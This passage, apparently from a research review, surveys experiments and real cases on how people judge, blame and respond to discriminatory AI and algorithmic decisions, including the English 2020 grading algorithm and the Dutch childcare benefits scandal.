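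This does not establish that people generally care more about losing than about discrimination, because failing was the worst possible personal result, while the bias could have been much more obvious. An "error" might mean wrongly passing someone, so participants could not tell whether the algorithm harmed women or was too generous to them. In Lima and colleagues' experiment, an openly discriminatory hiring algorithm scored 2.1 points below the fair one, also on a seven-point scale. This difference is about five times the effect of the biased error rates and twice the effect of failing, although participants in Lima and colleagues' experiment had no personal stake in the decision.

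The effect of bias also depended on who built the algorithm. The published regression implies that bias lowered perceived fairness by about one point, roughly as much as failing did, when an outside company built the algorithm, but hardly at all when the organization's own staff built it. Wang and colleagues suggest that participants trusted an internal team to have a good reason for the uneven error rates.

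Women reacted about 0.56 points more strongly to failing than men did. The effect was also 1.14 points larger among people without a bachelor's degree than among those with a postgraduate degree. Wang and colleagues think education may help people look beyond their own interests. However, only 70 participants had a postgraduate degree, and people with more education may differ in other ways, such as how much they need better-paid tasks.

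Men and women did not differ significantly in their reaction to the bias, even though the biased version was more accurate than the unbiased one for men and less accurate for women.

### An experiment that would separate loss from discrimination

A two-by-two experiment would randomly vary whether participants pass or fail and whether the algorithm discriminates against their group.

| | Algorithm treats groups equally | Algorithm marks down the participant's group |
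|---|---|---|
| **Participant passes** | Ordinary success | Success despite discrimination |
| **Participant fails** | Ordinary loss | Loss to a discriminatory algorithm |

Suppose average perceived fairness in the top row, among those who pass, is 5.5 without discrimination and 4.5 with it, and in the bottom row, among those who fail, it is 4 and 2. Discrimination then lowers perceived fairness by one point among those who pass and by two among those who fail. The extra point is the interaction, and it would mean that people object more to discrimination when they also lose. If discrimination lowered both rows equally, the effects of losing and of discrimination would add up, with no interaction.

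The bottom-right group would still not know whether discrimination had caused their own failure. Some of them should therefore be told that the algorithm would have passed identical work from someone it did not discriminate against. Comparing their reactions with those of the rest of the bottom-right group would separate the effect of being failed by a discriminatory algorithm from the effect of failing because of discrimination.

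The researchers should ask separately how fair the decision was to the participant and how fair the algorithm is to everyone. They could also adapt the questions in *The Comparative Status Hypothesis* about how much a person's race, the decision-maker's prejudice and the person's qualifications each contributed to a refusal of funding. The answers would show whether participants blamed discrimination or themselves.

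Some studies contain parts of this design. In *Feeling younger and identifying with older adults*, Armenta, Stroebe and colleagues (2017) asked Americans aged 50 to 75 to imagine applying for a job. In one version, the interviewer was biased against older people and had recently filled 80 percent of positions with people under 50, although half the candidates were older. In the other, the interviewer judged competence and chose equal numbers from each age group. One of the three experiments also varied whether applicants were rejected or heard nothing, but Armenta and colleagues reported only the results for rejected applicants. They measured self-esteem and health, not fairness or trust, and the interviewer was human.

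Kim and colleagues varied whether the participant or a friend lost, but they had no neutral version. *I think this is fair* (2025) removed the influence of personal outcomes by not telling participants how an AI system had rated their own credit. This helps in assessing the system, but it can't show how people react to losing.

Wang and colleagues come closest to answering this question, because their study covers all four combinations of outcome (pass or fail) and error rates (biased or unbiased). They did not report whether the effect of bias depended on the outcome, and their sample could reliably have detected only an interaction of about 0.6 points or more, which is larger than the average effect of bias. Detecting one of 0.4 points would take roughly 1,400 people. Reanalyzing their data would still give a first estimate, but it would be imprecise and apply to uneven error rates, not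 open discrimination.

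## How do these reactions differ from general attitudes toward AI?

A general attitude toward AI is a person's overall favorable or unfavorable view of it. A reaction to a discriminatory decision is directed at something specific, such as hiring software that marked down women or the company that used it. Neither reliably predicts the other. For example, someone who enjoys using a chatbot every day may be furious about a biased hiring tool, and someone who fears that AI will take people's jobs may never have thought about bias.

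Liu and Moore (2025), in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, asked the same people about their general attitudes toward AI and about a single judgment by an AI system in a story. They measured general attitudes with the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale, a validated questionnaire with 12 statements about the benefits of AI and eight about its dangers. The table compares the two approaches, with an example from each.

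| | General attitude | Reaction to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| What people judge | AI as a whole | One decision, the system that made it or the organization that used it |
| When researchers ask | At any time | After people learn of the decision |
| Example | "I think artificial intelligence is dangerous" | "I trust the AI's judgement in this case" |

Two people who agree that AI is dangerous may be thinking of different things, such as a chatbot and a weapon. Studies of public opinion often don't specify which kind of AI they mean. Of the 251 studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, 99 were about AI in general and only 18 were about automated decision-making. The review found that attitudes depend heavily on what the AI is for. People tend to support it when it seems to help a human, as in medical diagnosis, and to be more doubtful when it replaces human judgment or threatens civil liberties.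 A single score for attitudes toward AI averages over these differences.

### What polls show

Polls in 2026 found widespread unease about AI in the United States. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens in March and April to choose all the words that described how they felt about advances in AI. Fifty-four percent chose "cautious," 47 percent chose "concerned" and 38 percent chose "skeptical." Skepticism here means doubt about where the technology is going, which a person can have while still accepting a particular AI decision without question.

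Americans are especially reluctant to let AI make important decisions alone. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 72 percent of adults have used at least one major AI tool, and 27 percent use AI every day. Yet fewer than one in 10 would let it make the final decision, without human supervision, on hiring, loans, college admission or parole. This question is closer to the subject of the discrimination experiments, but it still doesn't mention bias. People may object because they think software makes mistakes, want someone to appeal to, or find it degrading for a machine to judge a person.

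Some polls about AI ask about discrimination. *Support for Policies to Prevent AI Discrimination and Bias* (Voss, 2026) reports on a national survey from May 2026. Three-quarters of respondents favored a new requirement on companies that use AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing, and 53 percent strongly favored it. Voss concludes that people want companies to have to prove that their systems do not discriminate. In a breakdown from The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the advocacy group that received Voss's report, support was 81 percent among Democrats and 72 percent among Republicans. By race, it ranged from 63 percent among Asian Americans to 81 percent among Black respondents.

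These figures measure support for a policy, and people can support a rule against discrimination without recognizing discrimination when they see it. The survey question also doesn't seem to have mentioned any trade-off. Republicans and Democrats were much closer on the principle in Voss's survey than when Mourali and colleagues made participants choose between accuracy and a smaller gap between groups.

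### Why a poll cannot replace an experiment

Polls on general attitudes toward AI measure what people think before they have a specific case to judge. Suppose a poll shows that 60 percent of the public is worried about AI, and a bank then admits that its software charged Black customers higher interest rates. The bank can't predict from the poll how many people will be angry, because that depends on what the software did, whom it harmed, whether people believe the report, and whom they hold responsible. Many people who aren't worried about AI may still be angry about racial discrimination.

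A poll also has no comparison group. If people rate a biased algorithm as unfair, some may object to the bias and others to the use of any algorithm. An experiment can separate these objections by comparing ratings of a discriminatory algorithm with ratings of a fair one, as Lima and colleagues did. Any general dislike of algorithms lowers both average ratings, so it largely cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

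When researchers compare reactions to an algorithm with reactions to a person, dislike of algorithms affects only one of the two groups. Lee's participants considered hiring by an algorithm less fair than hiring by a manager, even though neither had discriminated. An experiment that measures anger only after discrimination therefore mixes people's response to the discrimination with their opinion of who or what should make the decision.

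### Outrage before any discrimination

Bigman and colleagues measured outrage twice in one of their AeonTech studies to deal with this problem. Participants first read only that either an algorithm or a human resources specialist screened the company's applicants, and rated their outrage at its hiring practices from 0 to 100. They then learned about the discrimination against women and answered the same questions. The table gives the averages for the 458 people who passed the checks.

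| Outrage at the company | Algorithm | Human specialist | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news of discrimination | 23.58 | 11.42 | 12.16 |
| After the news | 64.50 | 60.15 | 4.35 |
| Increase | 40.92 | 48.73 | −7.81 |

Before they knew of any discrimination, participants were about 12 points more outraged at the company that used an algorithm than at the one that used a specialist. They also considered it less acceptable for the algorithm to screen résumés (57 out of 100, compared with 73 for the specialist). The news of discrimination then increased outrage by about 8 points less when the algorithm was responsible. This left a gap of about 4 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.144).

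Taken alone, the final ratings suggest that people respond in the same way to discrimination by an algorithm and by a person, while the increases suggest that people are more lenient toward the algorithm. The smaller increase was statistically significant (p = 0.013), and in the mediation analysis, lower perceived prejudice accounted for about 5 of the 8 points. This fits the algorithmic outrage deficit that Bigman and colleagues found in their other studies.

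However, subtracting the first rating from the second makes sense only if participants stayed angry about the algorithm and then also became angry about the discrimination. They may instead have stopped thinking about the screening method once they learned that the company hired almost no women. In that case, the second rating alone measures their response to the discrimination, and it shows no sign of leniency. The 95 percent confidence interval for the final gap runs from about −1.5 to 10 points, so the company with the algorithm may have provoked noticeably more outrage than the other company but is unlikely to have provoked much less.

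The limits of the scale could also explain the smaller increase. Participants who read about the algorithm started higher, so they had less room to become angrier before reaching 100. The news raised their average by 54 percent of the remaining distance, compared with 55 percent for participants who read about the human specialist, so by this measure its effect was almost the same in both groups.

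Bigman and colleagues suggest that the first set of questions may have affected answers to the second. Participants who had just said they disliked the use of an algorithm may have started from that rating and given a higher one later than they otherwise would have. Researchers could avoid this by asking some people only before the news and others only after it. They could also ask separately about the use of an algorithm and the treatment of women, instead of using one question about "hiring practices" to cover both.

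Under either interpretation, discrimination mattered far more than the use of AI. Replacing the specialist with an algorithm was associated with 12 more points of outrage, while the news of discrimination added more than 40 points in both groups.

### One biased tool and algorithms in general

Reactions to a biased system are hard to separate from general attitudes if those reactions include changing one's mind about AI as a whole. *Michael is better than Mehmet* tested for this change in an experiment with 260 German speakers, who tried what they thought was a real hiring algorithm. For each of two jobs, they saw eight male applicants, each with a photo, a short career history and a suitability score. They could change the scores before seeing the two finalists the algorithm had supposedly chosen.

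Two of the eight applicants had Turkish names, and each had a German counterpart with equivalent qualifications. In the unbiased version, both applicants in a pair received nearly the same score. In the biased version, the Turkish applicant scored 10 percentage points lower and never became a finalist. Afterwards, participants rated statements about the tool, such as "The algorithm has evaluated all applicants fairly", and about algorithms in general, such as "Algorithms do not favor anyone". The last two columns of the table divide users of the biased version by whether they later reported a bias in favor of German applicants.

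| Average rating | Unbiased version (130 people) | Biased version (130) | Biased, noticed (54) | Biased, not noticed (76) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **This algorithm** | | | | |
| Objectivity, 1 to 5 | 3.97 | 3.43 | 2.73 | 3.92 |
| Fairness, 1 to 5 | 3.67 | 3.24 | 2.44 | 3.80 |
| Performance, 1 to 5 | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.39 | 4.07 |
| **Algorithms in general** | | | | |
| Objectivity, 1 to 7 | 4.67 | 4.41 | 3.74 | 4.89 |
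| Fairness, 0 to 100 | 46.5 | 45.9 | 38.7 | 51.1 |

People who used the biased version rated the tool as significantly less objective, less fair and worse at its job than people who used the unbiased version did. The effects were moderate, with a Cohen's d of about 0.6 for objectivity and 0.4 for fairness. The two groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of algorithms in general or in their views on whether algorithms should make moral decisions. With 130 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small change in general attitudes, but it would probably have detected one as large as the drop in the tool's ratings.

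#### Did noticing the bias change people's minds?

Participants who noticed the bias had a much lower opinion of algorithms in general than those who didn't. They rated the fairness of algorithms in general 12 points lower out of 100, or about 0.9 standard deviations. People may generalize from a system they recognize as biased, but the researchers didn't randomly assign who would notice the bias. People who already distrusted algorithms may have looked harder for problems, or been more willing to answer "yes" when asked about bias. Fifteen of the 130 people who used the unbiased version also reported a bias in favor of Germans.

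Most of the 12-point gap in views of algorithms' general fairness probably existed before anyone used the tool. Suppose that the bias affected only the 54 people who noticed it, about 42 percent of their group. If noticing it had lowered their view of algorithms by 12 points, the group's average would have been about 5 points below the unbiased group's. It was only half a point below, which implies an average drop of about 1.3 points among those who noticed, or roughly a tenth of the gap. This estimate is imprecise, and the true drop could be as large as 10 points.

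The same calculation shows a larger effect on opinions of the tool itself. The group's average rating of its fairness was 0.43 points lower, which means a drop of about one point for each person who noticed the bias, or most of the 1.4-point gap between those who noticed and those who didn't. Seeing the bias apparently lowered people's opinion of the tool a good deal but their belief in the fairness of algorithms very little. The results for general objectivity are less clear, because a drop of about 0.6 points per person would explain roughly half of that gap.

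The researchers suggest that people who notice bias may already be more skeptical of algorithms. They asked participants about the fairness of algorithms before and after the task, but the published analysis does not compare the earlier answers of those who later noticed the bias with the earlier answers of those who missed it. That comparison would show whether the skepticism came first.

### Algorithmic transference

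Other experiments suggest that people generalize from one system to another. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants, mainly on mistakes by government agencies. One study used a scenario based on a real case in Arkansas, where the state cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32 without explanation. Some participants read that an algorithm had recalculated her hours, and others read that a person had. They then rated how likely the algorithm or person doing the same job in Kentucky was to miscalculate.

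The average rating on a scale from 1 to 7 was 5.32 for the algorithm in Kentucky and 4.84 for the person. The gap was also about half a point in a sample matched to the US population and in a sample of people who worked or had trained in technology. Longoni and colleagues call this *algorithmic transference*, meaning that people generalize more from one algorithm's failure to another algorithm than from one person's failure to another person.

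One explanation, drawn from research on social groups, is that people seem to think of algorithms as a group they don't belong to, and they tend to see members of such groups as more alike than members of their own. In a study of unemployment benefits with 502 people, participants rated algorithms in different states as more similar to one another (5.60 out of 7) than human employees in different states (4.46). In the mediation analysis, perceived similarity accounted for about 0.5 points of the 0.7-point gap in expected failure between algorithms and employees. Participants' scores on a quiz about AI made no difference, so the effect does not seem to come from ignorance of the technology.

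Longoni and colleagues then made the algorithms seem less similar by telling some participants that states hire different contractors, so the algorithms have little in common. The expected likelihood of failure for another algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for another person, and the remaining gap was not significant. The researchers argue that if participants simply disliked algorithms, they would have expected the second one to fail whatever they read about contractors. This is reasonable evidence that perceived similarity matters. But the researchers came close to telling participants that one algorithm's failure is weak evidence about another's, so some may have followed the hint.

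Human supervision also removed the effect. After reading about an algorithm's failure in Michigan, participants rated the likelihood of mistakes in Ohio at 5.39 if an algorithm decided alone but 4.30 if it only assisted a person. Longoni and colleagues think people stop seeing the system as an outsider when a person is involved. A simpler explanation is that participants expected the person to catch the algorithm's mistakes.

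Every participant in these experiments read about a failure. Afterward, people expected the second algorithm to do worse than a second person, but some of that gap could have been there already. Without a group that read about no failure, we can't tell how much the news lowered expectations of the second algorithm. The stories were also about incorrect calculations and false accusations of fraud, and none said that the system had treated one social group worse than another.

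### Prior attitudes and trust in a verdict

General attitudes toward AI can also influence a particular reaction. Liu and Moore studied this in three preregistered experiments with a total of 804 people. In their stories, an AI system looked for unusual patterns in the decisions of judges and bank employees. One story described a loan manager who was unusually likely to reject mortgage requests from same-sex couples. In every story, the AI reported possible discrimination by a person and did not discriminate itself. Participants rated how much they trusted its judgment and how fair they thought it was.

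People with a more positive view of AI's benefits trusted its verdict more in two of the three experiments. The correlation was 0.19 in the first, −0.01 in the second and 0.41 in the third. Even in the third, general attitudes accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation in trust. Attitudes were only weakly related to whether people wanted to act on the verdict, for example by investigating the loan manager, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.11.

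The AI's finding had more effect on whether people wanted to act. Participants, most of whom were politically left of center, were roughly half a standard deviation less willing to act when the finding suited conservative views, such as when the AI flagged a judge who unusually often supported claims against polluting companies. Participants with the same opinion of AI could therefore react quite differently to the same system, depending on whose conduct it flagged.

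Liu and Moore treat general attitudes as views participants already held, but they presented the attitude questions and the stories in random order. Some participants therefore gave their opinion of AI just after reading about an AI that had detected possible prejudice, which could have improved that opinion. The results also may not apply to an AI that discriminates. Someone who thinks highly of AI might be slower to accept that a system was biased, or more disappointed on learning that it was.

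### When do reactions spread?

The hiring experiment and the research on transference seem to disagree about whether people generalize because they measured different things. Longoni and colleagues asked about another algorithm with the same job in another state, while *Michael is better than Mehmet* measured beliefs about algorithms as a whole. A person who hears that Arkansas's benefits software failed can sensibly worry about Kentucky's without deciding that algorithms in general are unfair. Participants in the transference studies also read that the system had failed, whereas most users of the biased hiring tool noticed nothing wrong with it.

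Reactions probably spread most easily to systems that seem similar to the one that failed, such as a second hiring tool from the same company rather than a translation app. People's existing feelings also matter. In a study with 400 participants, Longoni and colleagues found that the gap between algorithms and people was larger among those who were less comfortable with new technology. The gap was significant only for people who scored above about 3.2 on a five-point scale of discomfort, where the average was 3.4. A publicized failure may therefore mainly confirm doubts people already had, which could explain why those who noticed the bias in the hiring tool were so negative about algorithms in general.

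How far people generalize from an AI's mistake may also depend on the kind of mistake. A research abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) reports that people judge AI by what humans find easy or difficult. When an AI fails at something easy for a human, they infer too much about its other abilities. Rejecting an applicant for mentioning a women's chess club might look like a mistake a human recruiter would easily avoid, which could lead people to doubt everything else the software does. However, none of the experiments in this research tested discrimination, and some people may see bias as a moral failing unrelated to competence.

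People's beliefs about the cause of the bias could also affect how they view other AI tools. If they think a tool discriminates because sexist programmers built it, they have little reason to suspect tools from other companies. If they find out that it copied past human decisions, they may expect the same problem wherever software learns from such decisions. Lima and colleagues found this kind of effect when they explained to participants how an algorithm learns. The explanation changed participants' view of algorithms in general but barely changed their reaction to the particular case, the reverse of what happened with the biased hiring tool.

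If transference applies to discrimination as it does to wrong calculations, a discriminatory algorithm could provoke less anger than a discriminatory manager and still do more damage to people's confidence in similar systems elsewhere. This is because people may treat the manager as one bad individual and the algorithm as typical of its kind.

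## What do people do after they judge an AI decision discriminatory?

When people learn that an AI system has discriminated, they put more blame on whoever built or used it, and they say they would be more willing to criticize or cheat the company. Whether they act on these intentions is largely unknown. The main evidence on how people divide blame comes from three experiments with 1,153 participants. Another nine experiments, with about 2,000 participants, measured intentions but not actions. Researchers have to rely on public scandals for evidence of real behavior, such as those over school grades in England and childcare benefits in the Netherlands, where discrimination was only one of several grievances.

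### Who gets the blame?

In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima and colleagues tested how people divide blame among an AI system, its developer and the organization that uses it. In the first study, 209 people read that a technology firm's AI system had rejected a job applicant named Taylor. Some participants got no reason for the decision, some read that Taylor lacked experience, and the rest read that the system rejected her because she is a woman.

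The other two studies, with 406 and 538 people, described an imaginary emergency room. An AI system classified Taylor as non-critical despite symptoms of a heart attack or, in some versions of the last study, kidney failure. The researchers again varied the reason, and also whether Taylor saw a doctor and received medication or died without proper care.

Participants rated on a scale from 0 to 6 how much blame each party deserved. The table shows what percentage of the variation in blame each factor explained, excluding variation due to the other factors. Lima and colleagues treat 2 percent as a small effect and 6 percent as a medium one.

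| | AI system | Developer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reason for the decision** | | | |
| Hiring | 1% (not significant) | 17% | 8% |
| Hospital, first study | 2% | 6% | 2% |
| Hospital, second study | 0% (not significant) | 7% | 1% |
| **Whether the patient died** | | | |
| Hospital, first study | 2% | 2% | 7% |
| Hospital, second study | 4% | 3% | 8% |

A discriminatory reason mainly increased blame of the developer and hardly changed blame of the AI system itself. The patient's death mainly increased blame of the hospital. Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame each party for what it controls, since developers decide how a system reaches its decisions and users, such as the hospital, decide where to rely on it.

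Openly rejecting an applicant for being a woman is illegal, so few real systems would give that reason. The last study therefore included a more realistic case in which the system used race to assess a patient with possible kidney failure, as doctors sometimes do. Participants considered this about as unfair as the gender-based decisions, and the effects on blame were similar.

In these studies, people blamed the developer and user about as much when the AI decision came with a nondiscriminatory reason as when it came with no reason. This gives little support to some scholars' hope that AI systems that explain their decisions will make it easier to hold people responsible.

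#### Why some people blame the machine

Many participants blamed the AI system. Lima and colleagues sorted the comments of 993 people by how they justified their rating. The 417 who pointed to the system's own role blamed it about 1.8 points more than others did, and the 174 who rejected the idea of blaming software blamed it about 1.4 points less. The researchers' statistical model explained 3 percent of the variation in blame of the AI system without the comments and 44 percent with them, mostly because of these two views and comments about programming and use.

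That comparison exaggerates the influence of people's beliefs about machines. Participants wrote the comments to justify ratings they had just given, so those who had chosen 6 were naturally more likely to blame the system in their comments.

Participants showed little sign of shifting blame from the people responsible to the software, which is a common worry. Those who pointed to the system's role blamed the developer slightly more as well, by about 0.3 points. Participants also gave humans more of the duty to make sure decisions were correct. In the hiring study, ratings of this duty averaged 4.1 for the developer, 4.0 for the firm and 2.7 for the AI system, and did not depend on the reason for the rejection.

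People do not always blame the developer most for bias. In the experiment on bias against Black applicants, participants who learned that the algorithm had copied past human decisions blamed the company more and the developers less. The explanation "because she is a woman" sounds like a rule that a programmer wrote, whereas a record of biased hiring implicates the employer.

### Criticizing the company

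A company may have to choose between an accurate algorithm that favors men and a less accurate one that treats men and women equally. In *Is It Fair to be Accurate?*, Vancompernolle Vromman, Hericher and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 484 people in the United Kingdom to test how this choice affects what people would say about the company.

Participants read that a company called FloCos was setting up an AI system to select job applicants or, in the second experiment, to decide which employees to dismiss. They saw both options and learned which one FloCos had chosen. They then rated, from 1 to 7, their condemning emotions (anger, contempt and disgust) and praising emotions (gratitude and moral admiration). They also rated how likely they were to speak badly or well of the company.

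In the first two experiments, participants read only that the fair algorithm was less accurate. In the third, the biased algorithm was always accurate, and the fair one was accurate either 90 or 60 percent of the time. At 60 percent, four in 10 people hired would lack the required skills.

| Average emotion, 1 to 7 | Condemning: biased / fair | Cohen's d | Praising: biased / fair | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
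| Hiring | 2.58 / 1.74 | 0.60 | 1.73 / 2.32 | 0.49 |
| Dismissal | 2.87 / 2.16 | 0.44 | 1.57 / 2.40 | 0.70 |
| Hiring, fair algorithm 90% accurate | 2.27 / 1.43 | 0.69 | 1.74 / 2.73 | 0.69 |
| Hiring, fair algorithm 60% accurate | 2.33 / 1.75 | 0.45 | 1.83 / 2.23 | 0.30 (not significant) |

Two of the paper's effect sizes do not match its published averages. The paper reports 0.70 for condemnation in the dismissal story and 0.45 for praise at 60 percent accuracy, but calculating them from the averages gives 0.44 and 0.30, the values shown here.

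The effects were mostly medium in size, but the emotions were weak. Every average rating was well below the midpoint of 4, even when FloCos knowingly chose the biased algorithm. Few participants felt strongly, perhaps because they read about unequal chances rather than a particular woman who lost a job.

In the mediation analysis, choosing the biased algorithm raised people's intention to criticize FloCos by 0.42 to 0.72 points through condemning emotions. Choosing the fair one raised their intention to speak well of the company by 0.30 to 0.52 points through praising emotions, except at 60 percent accuracy, where the estimate was 0.14 and not significant. Mediation analysis provides only limited evidence that the emotions caused the intentions. Ratings of condemnation and intended criticism correlated at 0.67 to 0.78, so some participants may hardly have distinguished between the two.

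#### Does a large loss of accuracy reduce praise?

Vancompernolle Vromman and colleagues conclude that people approve of a fair algorithm only if it remains accurate enough, but the evidence for this is suggestive, not firm. Choosing the fair algorithm raised praise by 0.99 points when it was 90 percent accurate, which is significant, and by 0.40 points when it was 60 percent accurate, which is not. The published statistics imply that the difference between these two effects could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08).

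Participants condemned FloCos less for choosing the fair algorithm than for choosing the biased one, even when the fair algorithm was 60 percent accurate. They seem more tolerant of inaccuracy than the participants in Mourali and colleagues' study, who mostly refused to give up 15 or 20 points of accuracy to reduce a gap between groups. But the biased algorithm at FloCos openly favored men over women with the same skills, while the one in Mourali and colleagues' study applied one rule to everyone. Mourali and colleagues also had participants choose an algorithm themselves, and people may hesitate to choose an inaccurate system but still not condemn a company for choosing one.

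### Getting even

Customers who feel mistreated may also take advantage of the company. In *Understanding the Impact of Algorithmic Discrimination on Unethical Consumer Behavior*, Sun, Pei and colleagues (2025) report four experiments with 835 people in China. Some participants first imagined that a company's AI agent had discriminated against them. All participants then read about a customer who could profit at a company's expense. In the first experiment, a restaurant charged 220 for a meal that should have cost 260. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether they would act like a customer who took advantage of the opportunity.

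| Opportunity | After discrimination | No discrimination | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not reporting a restaurant's billing error | 3.46 | 2.28 | 0.62 |
| Not reporting a hotel's error | 3.38 | 2.61 | 0.40 |
| Using an expired coupon | 3.21 | 1.71 | 1.00 |
| Using an expired coupon, second experiment | 3.83 | 2.41 | 0.89 |

The effects, calculated here from the published averages, range from moderate to large. Participants became more willing to cheat after discrimination, but on average they still leaned against it, with all averages below the midpoint of the scale. People may be more or less honest when real money is involved and they might be caught.

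Sun and colleagues argue that people who have suffered discrimination expect to feel less guilty about cheating the AI agent. Expected guilt was about one point lower after discrimination. In the first experiment, however, expected guilt and willingness to cheat had a correlation of −0.90, so they were almost the same measure in reverse. Someone who has decided that keeping the money is acceptable would expect to feel little guilt.

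The experiments don't show whether discrimination matters more than other kinds of bad treatment, because participants in the comparison group imagined no mistreatment at all. A rude waiter or a cold meal might have made people just as willing to keep the money. The effect was stronger among people who believe in returning harm for harm, which fits a desire for revenge, but other mistreatment could prompt that desire too. The experiments never included a human who discriminated, so they cannot show whether people retaliate less against an algorithm.

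### Joining a protest

People can also respond to discrimination by supporting the group it harms. In the master's thesis *When AI Discriminates*, Akay (2025) tested whether news of discrimination against women makes people more willing to take collective action. The 337 participants in Turkey and 342 in the United States each read an invented news report about discrimination by AI systems, discrimination by people, or an unrelated subject.

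Participants then rated how much the AI systems, people or industry in the report threatened women, and how likely they themselves were to donate, attend a protest or sign a petition for women's equal treatment. The American questionnaire also included sharing posts on social media.

| Average rating, 1 to 7 | AI discriminated | People discriminated | Unrelated report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Turkey** | | | |
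| Threat to women | 4.52 | 5.56 | 3.26 |
| Intention to act | 5.76 | 5.74 | 5.62 |
| **United States** | | | |
| Threat to women | 5.01 | 5.50 | 3.97 |
| Intention to act | 5.11 | 4.69 | 5.15 |

In both countries, participants saw AI systems that discriminated as less of a threat to women than they saw people who did (d of about 0.7 in Turkey and 0.3 in the United States). Their ratings of how much discrimination the reports described did not differ significantly between the AI and human versions, so they did not simply overlook the AI's discrimination.

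The threat ratings are hard to compare because each group rated something different. Participants who read about AI rated AI systems, those who read about people rated "industry experts", and those who read the unrelated report rated farming or the service industry. Some of the differences could reflect opinions participants held before reading the reports. The American report about people described "specialized officials", but the questions mistakenly still referred to industry experts.

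Neither kind of discrimination significantly changed intentions to act. With a little over 110 people in each group, the studies could have missed a small effect. Intentions were also high to begin with, especially in Turkey, which left little room for an increase. Women were more willing to act than men in both countries, by 0.7 to 0.8 points, so the questions were sensitive enough to show differences between people.

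Akay suggests that the neutral tone of the reports may not have stirred the anger and sympathy that motivate collective action. Participants may also have doubted that acting would change anything. A single news report is a weak stimulus, because most people already have a view on women's equality and one more example of discrimination may not change what they are willing to do about it.

### The English grading algorithm

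People acted against an algorithm in England in August 2020, a case Heaton, Nichele and colleagues (2023) describe in *The algorithm will screw you*. A levels, the exams that decide many university places, had been canceled because of the pandemic, so the exam regulator, Ofqual, awarded grades using an algorithm that combined teachers' assessments with each school's results over the previous three years. About 39 percent of results were lower than teachers had predicted, nearly all by one grade, and many students missed the grades that universities or employers required.

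The government at first defended the algorithm as a way to prevent grade inflation. After a public outcry, it withdrew the results on August 17, four days after students received them, and awarded the teachers' grades instead. The head of Ofqual and the most senior civil servant at the Department for Education left their posts.

Inequality was one of the main complaints. The algorithm gave heavy weight to schools' past results, so a strong student at a school with a weak record could lose out, and students from wealthier backgrounds were favored. Ofqual reported that it had found no grading bias.

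Students also objected for reasons other than discrimination. Heaton and colleagues cite research by Bhopal and Myers, who surveyed 583 students and interviewed 53 more. Only 21 percent of those surveyed were happy with their results, and students from every type of school felt that the algorithm took little or no account of them as individuals. Discrimination alone would not explain complaints from students at schools the algorithm favored. However, the survey ran from April to August, so it may also reflect frustration with the canceled exams.

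The circumstances also made protest easier than in most cases of algorithmic discrimination. Students could compare their grades with their teachers' predictions to see whether something had gone wrong. Hundreds of thousands of families received results on the same day, and many students had a university place at stake. There was also a simple remedy, because the teachers had already submitted grades. A rejected job applicant usually has only one decision to judge from, no large group affected at the same time, and no such ready remedy.

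#### Blame on Twitter

Heaton and colleagues analyzed 18,239 tweets about the algorithm, posted between August 12 and September 3. They looked for signs of blame in the grammar, such as whether the algorithm was the subject of an active verb. In one tweet, the algorithm had "caused today's chaos", and in another, a "racist, discriminatory and downright evil algorithm" was ruining lives. Twitter users also presented Ofqual and the government as responsible, especially toward the end of the period, but seldom students.

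In these results, people seem to blame the software more than the experiments on Taylor's case would suggest. However, the researchers collected only tweets that contained phrases such as "Ofqual algorithm" or "A level algorithm", so they would have missed anyone who blamed the education secretary without mentioning the algorithm. A tweet's grammar also doesn't reliably show whom the writer blames, because someone can write that an algorithm lowered a grade and still hold the government responsible for using it.

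Politicians and officials disagreed about blame too. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, appeared to blame Ofqual; Ofqual officials blamed generous teachers; and the prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm". An earlier analysis of the same tweets used software to rate their emotional tone. Tweets became more positive when the government withdrew the grades and sharply more negative after Johnson's remark. The negative shift may partly reflect people repeating the word "mutant", which the software could count as negative whatever they thought of the remark.

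### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authorities used a learning algorithm to flag childcare benefit applications that seemed to carry a high risk of fraud. Nationality was one of its criteria. According to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, officials wrongly accused many families of fraud, mostly those with dual nationality, and ordered some to repay tens of thousands of euros. The demands led to bankruptcies, mental health problems and broken families. The parliamentary report *Unprecedented Injustice* appeared in December 2020, and the government resigned in mid-January 2021.

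The resignation cannot be attributed to a discriminatory algorithm alone. Officials checked the flagged applications by hand, and the Dutch data protection authority found that both the automated selection and the officials' investigations were discriminatory. The false accusations and crushing debts would have been a scandal even if they had affected every nationality equally. Unlike English students, families accused of fraud also could not easily compare their treatment with that of others and discover that nationality had played a part.

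#### How civil servants responded

The scandal may have changed how officials treat advice from algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran an experiment with Dutch civil servants in February 2021, weeks after the government resigned. They asked each participant to imagine deciding which of three teachers should lose their job, and provided written evaluations and a score predicting each teacher's performance. The score came from either an algorithm or human experts. The teacher with the lowest score had the best written evaluation, so following the score meant ignoring strong evidence against it.

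Only 4.8 percent followed the score when it came from an algorithm, compared with 8.6 percent when it came from experts (p = 0.006). In two earlier experiments with Dutch citizens, the source of the score made no significant difference.

The researchers also gave the teacher with the lowest score either a typical Dutch surname or a Moroccan one. In March 2020, before the scandal peaked, citizens of Dutch descent were more likely to dismiss this teacher if the name was Moroccan (12.3 percent) than if it was Dutch (8.6 percent). In 2021, civil servants of Dutch descent were less likely to dismiss the teacher if the name was Moroccan (5.0 percent) than if it was Dutch (8.3 percent). The source of the score did not significantly change either pattern.

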